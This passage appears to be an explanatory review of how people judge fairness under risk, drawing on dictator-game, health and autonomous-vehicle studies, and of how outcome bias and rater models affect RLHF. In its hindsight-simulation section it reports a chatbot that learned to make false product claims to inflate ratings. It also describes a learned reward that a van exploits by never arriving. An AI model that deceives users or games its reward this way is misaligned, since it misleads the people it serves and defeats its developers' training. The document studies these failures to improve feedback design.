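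The developer could then fit a more flexible formula, such as the *Thurstonian* model used in *Utility Engineering*, which lets judgments of some outcomes vary more than judgments of others. Such a model can reproduce the 95% and 80% majorities with 2 each exactly halfway, if raters' judgments of 4 each vary more. Outcome comparisons alone would not show that this explanation is right, but the lottery choices would support it. If the raters also prefer Coin to both of its results, changing the formula for errors will not be enough, and the developer will have to include the draw in what the model scores.

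## What people choose for others under risk

Many of the arguments so far start from a judgment about an imagined case, such as that Coin is better than Give to Ann. Economists have tested how common these judgments are by letting people divide real money when the result depends on chance. Several of their experiments build on the *dictator game*, in which one person (the dictator) decides how to split a sum with a stranger, who has to accept the decision.

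### Giving away a chance to win

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, recruited 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and made half of them dictators. Each dictator had 100 tokens, worth $10, and made six decisions, one of which counted for payment. Five of the decisions differed in who faced the risk, but in each of them, giving x tokens resulted in an expected payoff of x for the recipient and 100 − x for the dictator.

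| Task | Recipient gets | Dictator gets | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave exactly 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gift | x for certain | 100 − x for certain | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| Chance of 100 | x% chance of 100 | 100 − x for certain | 15.6 | 49% | 12% |
| Chance of 50 | 2x% chance of 50 | 100 − x for certain | 15.4 | 39% | 12% |
| One winner | x% chance of 100 | 100 if the recipient loses | 18.2 | 57% | 16% |
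| Separate draws | x% chance of 100 | separate (100 − x)% chance of 100 | 16.3 | 54% | 16% |

One winner is Diamond's case with the dictator in Ann's place. Whatever the dictator does, one person gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Someone who judges only by final results, and even slightly prefers to win, should keep every token. But 33 of the 76 dictators gave some away. The 26 people who gave something in both One winner and Sure gift gave almost exactly the same amount on average in each. So a sizeable minority will give up some of their own chance of winning to give a stranger a chance, even when this cannot make the result more equal.

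The evidence that dictators also cared about equal results is weaker. If only expected amounts mattered, people would have given the same in all five tasks, but they gave significantly less in Chance of 100 than in Sure gift. Brock and colleagues conclude that neither expectations nor results alone can explain the choices. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment on *Dictating the Risk*, agree that results alone cannot explain them but doubt that expectations alone can be ruled out. They note that giving did not differ significantly between the most relevant tasks, and that the argument assumes people are neutral about risk. A dictator who dislikes risk may think that a 20% chance of $10 is worth less to the recipient than a sure $2, and so be less willing to pay for it. Freundt and Lange (2017) also warn that risk aversion may have a large effect on generosity. It could even increase gifts,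 because a dictator who wants to leave both people equally well off would have to compensate the recipient for the risk.

Krawczyk and Le Lec also object that the tasks differed in what they revealed about the dictator. A recipient who loses a lottery can't tell whether the dictator was selfish or the draw was unlucky, and Brock and colleagues acknowledge that some dictators may have used the risk to hide their selfishness.

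In the sixth task, each person's expected payoff was 50 tokens whatever the dictator did, and the dictator decided only how to divide the risk. At one extreme the recipient got 50 for certain while the dictator got 0 or 100, and at the other the positions were reversed. Twenty-two percent of dictators divided the risk equally, and 16% took all of it themselves, which only 3% of recipients had expected. Dictators who gave more in Sure gift tended to divide the risk more equally.

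In all of these choices, fairness conflicts with the dictator's own interests. Half the dictators gave nothing even in Sure gift, so we can learn little from their other choices about what they think is fair between two strangers.

### A formula with both kinds of equality

*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) describes two brothers who love football. One of them, X, finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He could go secretly and feel guilty, or suggest to his brother, Y, that they toss a coin for it. The toss would give them equal chances, but X would feel envy if he lost.

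Saito's model allows for both feelings. It starts from a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 for results that are certain:

u(x, y) = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here x is X's own payoff and y is his brother's, α measures how much X minds being behind, and β how much he minds being ahead. The value of a prospect is then

δ·u(E[x], E[y]) + (1 − δ)·E[u(x, y)]

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal expectations.

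Suppose the ticket is worth 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.7. Going secretly is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to X, and letting Y have the ticket is worth −0.8. If they toss for it, each expects half a ticket, so the first part of the formula gives 0.5. The second part gives the average of 0.3 and −0.8, which is −0.25. X therefore offers the toss only if δ is above about 0.73.

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) explains why the formula needs both parts. Economists had mostly defined preferences about fairness only for outcomes that are certain, and the two obvious ways to extend them to lotteries match the ex post and ex ante formulas. The ex post formula takes the expected value of u, which satisfies independence but cannot account for fairness in people's chances. The ex ante formula applies u to each person's expected utility. It can favour the toss, but it violates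 independence and ignores inequality in the results. The published version adds that a person can care about both kinds of fairness, but then has no well-defined preferences about lotteries over their own payoff.

The model also predicts that a dictator with the same α and β who weights the two parts equally would give 50 tokens in Sure gift, 27 in Chance of 100 and none in One winner. Dictators who gave in One winner must therefore care more about expectations, or feel more guilt about being ahead, than this dictator would.

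One of the model's predictions fits less well. Giving 50 tokens in Chance of 50 makes the recipient certain to win, so both people end up with $5, just as they do when the dictator gives 50 in Sure gift. The model predicts that anyone who chooses this result in one task will choose it in the other, but 17 dictators chose it in Sure gift and only 9 in Chance of 50. The numbers are small, but a formula based only on payoffs and probabilities cannot explain such a difference, so the way the offer was presented may have mattered.

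Saito's formula describes what people choose. A planner who adopted it as a standard would average an ex ante score and an ex post score, and Fleurbaey objects that such averages can violate dominance.

### Before and after the draw

*Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied what people consider fair after others have taken risks. Participants chose between safe and risky options, and once the results were known, people could redistribute the earnings within a pair. Most favoured some redistribution, but many left unequal results alone because they cared only about whether both participants had had the same opportunities. Many also treated inequality between lucky and unlucky gamblers differently from inequality between gamblers and those who had played it safe. Impartial spectators showed the same patterns as people with money at stake, so self-interest does not explain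 them. However, the participants had chosen their own risks, and someone who would let a gambler's loss stand might still want to compensate a third party who never agreed to the gamble.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people who redistribute afterwards would have planned to do so. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 702 subjects in San Diego, who divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. There were twenty tickets, and the family with the winning one received $10. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the subject assigned the other ten. If the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B, a subject who wanted to equalize the families' overall chances would give two to A and eight to B.

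In some rounds, before subjects divided their ten tickets, they learned that one of the ten had won, but not which one. The computer's tickets no longer mattered, so equal chances now required giving five tickets to each family. In other rounds, subjects divided their tickets first, then received the same news and an unexpected chance to change the division.

Before the draw, most choices equalized the families' overall chances. After the draw, the share that did so was 34 percentage points lower, and the share that split the subject's own tickets evenly was 35 points higher. Subjects moved back and forth between the two rules as the rounds changed, and earlier rounds had little effect on later ones. When subjects could revise a choice, the most common pattern was to equalize overall chances first and then switch to an even split.

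The two rules conflict. If a subject gives B eight of their ten tickets, but always switches to an even split when one of those ten wins, A wins with the computer's eight tickets or with five of the subject's. That gives A a 65% chance overall, although the subject began by trying to make it 50%. The planner who keeps tossing the coin has a similar problem. In an example by Machina, a parent avoids it by telling a child who loses a toss for a treat, "sorry kid, you had your chance". Subjects who reasoned this way would never have switched.

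Subjects may have switched because they failed to stick to a plan. If so, those who foresaw this should have wanted to commit in advance. About 40% preferred to commit, and about 30% preferred to stay free to revise. But those who wanted to commit were the least likely to switch, which suggests that many of them just wanted to avoid answering twice. Those most likely to switch tended to want to stay free to revise.

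In another version, subjects wrote a complete plan before the draw. Many equalized overall chances and also left instructions to split their tickets evenly if one of those tickets won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of making people's positions equal now whenever luck has made them unequal. People apply this rule consistently, even though their choices together leave overall chances unequal.

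Andreoni and colleagues call the even split "ex post fair", but it divides only the chances of winning. One family gets $10 and the other gets nothing however the subject divides the tickets. A planner who judged by final results, and thought the families equally deserving, would have no preference among the divisions. Most subjects had a strict preference, so the experiment is good evidence that people value equal chances. It can't show whether they would give up a fair draw for an equal result, because no option gave each family $5.

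The timing of the question matters for anyone who collects human judgments to train a system. A reward model trained on raters' answers from before a draw would learn to make up for the tickets A already holds, while one trained on the same raters' answers from afterwards would learn to ignore them. Averaging the answers would produce a rule that hardly any of the raters had used.

### Questions about health

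In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) had students act as impartial spectators and choose between risks to other people's health. The students disliked ex ante inequality (unequal prospects) and were averse to risk when health losses were at stake. There was some evidence that they sought inequality in results, but it was much weaker than the evidence that they disliked unequal prospects. Since the students had nothing to gain, their choices support the finding from the dictator games that people care about chances.

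Hansen, Kjær and Gyrd-Hansen (2025), in *The Citizens' Distributional Preferences for Health Care Resource Allocations*, compare two ways of asking the public how to share out health care, randomly assigning each respondent to one. In the ex post version, respondents acted as social decision-makers and distributed care among other people who were already ill. In the ex ante version, they chose as if buying insurance for themselves, with an equal chance of ending up in any position. Both groups chose between allocations that followed different rules for maximizing health or spreading it equally.

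In the ex ante version, maximizing health received less support and equality received more, according to the paper as quoted in *Inequality aversion and option value* on the blog Healthcare Economist. Harsanyi used the same device, an equal chance of being anyone, to argue for maximizing the total instead. Suppose two illnesses are equally likely, and a health service can either give ten extra healthy years to patients with the first illness and none to those with the second, or give four years to everyone. The first policy offers an average of five years, but someone who dislikes risk may still choose the second because it guarantees some help. Hansen and colleagues explain their result by this kind of *option value*, the value of knowing that treatment will be available if one needs it.

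The way of asking changed the answers, but the two versions differed in more than timing. Respondents considered other people's certain needs in one version and their own possible needs in the other. A preference for equality in the insurance version might only reflect caution about one's own health, so it doesn't show that people who think ex ante care more about fairness.

A Swedish survey by IHE (2022), a health economics institute, separates these two differences, although it measured the value of treatment rather than views about fairness. The institute asked 513 people how much they would pay for hepatitis C treatment. The amounts were similar whether the question was ex ante or ex post, but varied more with who would benefit. They were highest when respondents paid only for themselves and lowest when they paid only for others. If the same is true of views about fairness, the switch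 from other people's health to the respondent's own may explain much of what Hansen and colleagues found.

Even small changes unrelated to timing can alter people's answers. *A Systematic Review of Elicitation Methods for Distributional Preferences in Healthcare* covers studies that ask people to choose between larger benefits for a few and smaller ones for many. Preferences changed substantially with the size of the population mentioned, or when the question described benefits as extra years of life instead of better quality of life. Only two studies estimated the point where people switch from concentrating benefits to spreading them, and their estimates differed widely.

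The ticket experiment gives the clearest evidence that the form of a question affects people's views about fairness, because the choices differed mainly in what subjects knew about the draw. The health studies make it likely that these effects are common, but they don't show that asking ex ante generally makes people more or less egalitarian.

### Questions about self-driving cars

The best-known survey about self-driving cars leaves out risk. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues used an online game to collect almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In the game, a car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The deaths are certain in either case. Players most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young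 over the old. They also weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked how a car should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. In a representative survey in Germany, people used an interactive picture of each situation to choose how the car should drive. Their choices differed significantly from a policy of only avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to protect other road users.

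Both studies found some willingness to put people outside the car first. The similarity is rough, because the Moral Machine's passengers are strangers to the player, while Krügel and Uhl's respondents put themselves at risk. The studies also recruited different people and offered different kinds of choice. The Moral Machine's preference for the young, for example, has no counterpart in a question about where to drive in a lane. We can't tell from these answers how much of any difference comes from replacing certain deaths with risks.

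Under the independence axiom, a choice between certain deaths should carry over to risks if each option has the same chance of causing those deaths and otherwise leads to the same result. Suppose someone would have the car kill one pedestrian rather than two passengers. If each manoeuvre instead had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending that way and otherwise harmed nobody, independence would require the same choice. People who chose differently would be violating independence, as many do in Allais's example.

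Even if people satisfy independence, their individual choices in the Moral Machine don't give an engineer enough information, because they show only which result is worse, not how much worse. If the risk to the pedestrian were 3 in 1,000 and the risk to the two passengers stayed at 1 in 1,000, the right manoeuvre would depend on how much worse two deaths are than one. Questions about distributing risk are therefore closer to what a trajectory planner has to decide. A direct test would show the same people the same road users and change only the probability of harm.

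Few similar tests have been run on language models, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given models a choice between a fair lottery and a fixed allocation among people with equal claims. Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study comes closest, but its patients did not clearly have equal claims. The ticket task avoids this problem because its families do have equal claims. Testing a model both before and after the draw would also show whether it switches rules as people do.

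## Grading an AI's decision before or after its result is known

Most subjects in the ticket experiment applied one rule before the draw and another after it. People can also rate an AI system's choices before or after the results are known. Early raters have to rely on what they can foresee, while later raters can consider what happened. When to rate is a separate question from whether fairness applies to chances or to results. The two questions are easy to confuse because reinforcement learning usually uses rewards from results that have already occurred.

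### Learning from realized rewards

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can either play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble. Suppose the gamble has an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10. Its expected reward is 0.5, so a system that maximizes expected reward should take it. But each training run of the gamble yields a reward of 11 or −10, never 0.5, and that reward determines how the policy changes.

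Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a, let R be the reward that follows, and let ∇ stand for the slope with respect to the policy's adjustable settings. Then

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(a)]

Each run gives one sample of the quantity in brackets on the right. A win pushes the policy towards gambling by 11, and a loss pushes it away by 10. Over many runs, the average push is 0.5 towards gambling, the same as if every run had given the expected reward. Statisticians call this kind of estimate *unbiased*.

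So a developer who trains on realized rewards is still maximizing an expectation. Whether the objective is ex post about fairness depends instead on how the developer defines R. It is if, for example, R is the sum of the square roots of Ann's and Bob's returns.

The method fails if the developer wants the welfare of expected returns but scores each run separately, because averaging those scores gives expected welfare instead. The algorithm has to average each person's returns across runs, Ann's and Bob's separately, before taking square roots.

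An unbiased estimate can also be inaccurate. If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a bystander, there is a 61% chance that no one dies in 500 runs, in which case training on those runs would penalize the action no more than a harmless one.

The argument assumes that R measures what the result is worth. But if R is a person's rating, it may instead measure what that person thinks of the decision after learning how it turned out.

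### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to evaluate medical decisions. In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. Success would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The researchers told students to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

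Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*. Across all the matched cases, students rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. When Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards, seven said that results should not count. All seven had still rated successes higher, and so had all four who said they hadn't let the result influence them.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. Another experiment made this less likely by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Someone could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing the gamble got an average rating of 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. Even choosing the sure $200 got a lower rating when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1).

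The effect has held up in much larger samples. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, and 0.64 higher among people who said that results should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death, and a later wave showed a similar gap. The survey's wording appears to give the successful operation an 8% risk of death and the failed one a 2% risk, in which case people gave the safer operation the lower rating.

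Ratings like these could make a system either too bold or too cautious with other people's lives. Suppose raters don't know the risk of an operation and judge the decision to operate by its result, giving 0.85 for a success and −0.05 for a death. Suppose they give 0 when the system advises against operating. If the risk of death is p, the expected rating for operating is

0.85(1 − p) − 0.05p

This is positive when p is below 94%. If we count only years of life, a success gives the patient 5 years and a death takes away 10, so operating is worthwhile only if p is below a third. A system that maximized the expected rating would recommend many operations that it should advise against. If raters instead gave −3 whenever a patient died, the limit would fall to 22%, and the system would advise against some operations that lengthen patients' lives on average.

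Raters who knew the risk would presumably give lower ratings when it was higher, which would reduce the first error. Both errors arise because raters are grading the decision, and the amount by which luck changes their grade need not match what the patient gains or loses. Judging by results does not itself cause either error. If raters scored a success at 5 and a death at −10, the average score would favour operating exactly when p was below a third.

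### What raters compare

The same issue affects systems that learn from comparisons. In many robotics and game tasks, raters watch two short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that raters compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each segment, and they put this sum into the Bradley–Terry model. Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare *regret* instead, which measures how far the choices in a segment fell short of the best ones available. The formula is

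regret = the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps in the segment

V*(s) is the expected reward from state s if every later choice is the best one, and Q*(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a first and choosing the best actions after that. For the gamble with an even chance of 11 or −10, the two measures are:

| Segment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled and won | 11 | 0 |
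| Gambled and lost | −10 | 0 |
| Played safe | 0 | 0.5 |

When a gamble is the better choice but loses through bad luck, a rater who compares partial returns prefers playing safe, while a rater who compares regret prefers the gamble.

Now suppose a win pays 9 instead of 11. The gamble's expected reward is then −0.5, so the system should play safe. Raters who always prefer the higher partial return would still rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last, so the developer can't learn from their answers whether the system should gamble. Raters who compare regret would change their answers. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of regret always identify the best policies, while comparisons of partial return may not. They relate this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, since comparing regret amounts to comparing lotteries.

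This advantage depends on the raters already knowing that the gamble is worth taking. If they misjudge the odds, the system will learn their mistake.

To see whether partial return or regret describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and most moves subtracted a small amount. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Prediction error was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. But every move in this task had a predictable effect, so regret differed from partial return only by also counting how much the van's position had improved or worsened. The result therefore shows that people care where a path is leading, but it doesn't show whether they excuse bad luck.

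In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare segments. In one experiment, they taught people to calculate partial return or a measure equivalent to regret, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked each person to compare 50 pairs. In others, they changed only the question. Each group had nine or ten people. The table shows the share of answers that matched the preference model the researchers wanted people to follow.

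| Change | Target model | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| The same question, with random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Training clearly worked, and people agreed more with the regret rule (6.3 on a seven-point scale) than with the partial return rule (4.2). When people moved on to a new task with a spaceship, only the training in partial return still had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people out.

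The last row matters most for outcome bias, because it comes from the only experiment that involved luck. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another one at random, so a good choice could end badly. When people were asked about decision-making, their answers matched the regret model slightly less often, but the drop was not statistically significant. The experiment had so few people that it could have missed a modest effect, but developers shouldn't assume that rewording the question will remove outcome bias.

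Better agreement with a model also doesn't guarantee a better reward function. After training in partial return, the learned rewards often led to poor driving. One reason is that adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher total. But it can make the reward for each step positive instead of negative, in which case the van collects the most reward by never arriving.

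*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if raters compare regret while the developer assumes they compare partial return. The learned scores then measure how far each action falls short of the best one. In the example, gambling scores 0 and playing safe scores −0.5, so a system that picks the action with the higher score chooses correctly. But the scores don't show how much worse losing is than winning, so if the odds later changed to make gambling the worse choice, the system would still gamble.

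### What raters cannot foresee

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. If we don't know what a physician knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the risk was high. We can also use results to learn about the risks of similar decisions in future. This is the best argument for giving AI systems feedback after results are known, since a system may have information that its raters lack.

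This argument underlies hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated consequence of a chatbot's advice before they judge it. Liang and colleagues tested the method with a chatbot that advised shoppers on three products and, unlike the shoppers, had a list of each product's features. Another language model played both the shopper and the rater, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product without the feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

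When raters gave their ratings right after the conversation, training raised the simulated shoppers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When raters learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs before rating, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18.

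Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to who predicts the result. A rater who hasn't yet used the product has to guess how well it will work, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. In the hindsight version, the simulation predicts the result without relying on what the chatbot said, so a false claim no longer raises the rating. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong. With a smaller and less accurate simulator, utility was still 0.12.

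They then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half a chatbot trained with hindsight. Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, average satisfaction was 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The study measured regret by whether buyers returned the product, and the rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

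These findings are compatible with the research on outcome bias because the shoppers had usually been misled rather than unlucky. The chatbot had the list of features, so it usually could have avoided the disappointment by describing the product accurately. In the bypass case, raters already knew everything the physician knew, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. Late feedback is therefore most useful when the system knows more than the rater, but it misleads most when the rater already knows the risks and the result depends on chance.

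Many decisions involve both hidden information and luck. If a chatbot recommends an operation and the patient dies, the chatbot may have understated the risk, or it may have given good advice to an unlucky patient. We can't tell which from a single result. The principle of full information doesn't support grading the advice by that result either, because the principle applies only when the same choice would be right whatever happened.

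A developer could instead show raters many simulated results of the same advice. If the chatbot said that 2% of patients die and 8 of 100 simulated patients do, the rater has some evidence that the chatbot understated the risk, and can also judge whether an 8% risk is worth taking. This would keep the main benefit of hindsight while making it harder for one death to dominate the rating. The method would still depend on the simulator, which could leave out a rare disaster. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related suggestion of collecting judgments of both results and decisions. A rater could then say that winning a lottery is better than losing it and still call buying the ticket a mistake.

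In the shopping study, the people who rated the advice also bore its consequences. When a decision puts third parties at risk, the simulation has to include what happens to them, or raters who see the simulated results will miss the same harms as raters who don't. A set of simulated results could also show raters whether the losses always fall on the same person, on a different person each time, or on everyone at once.
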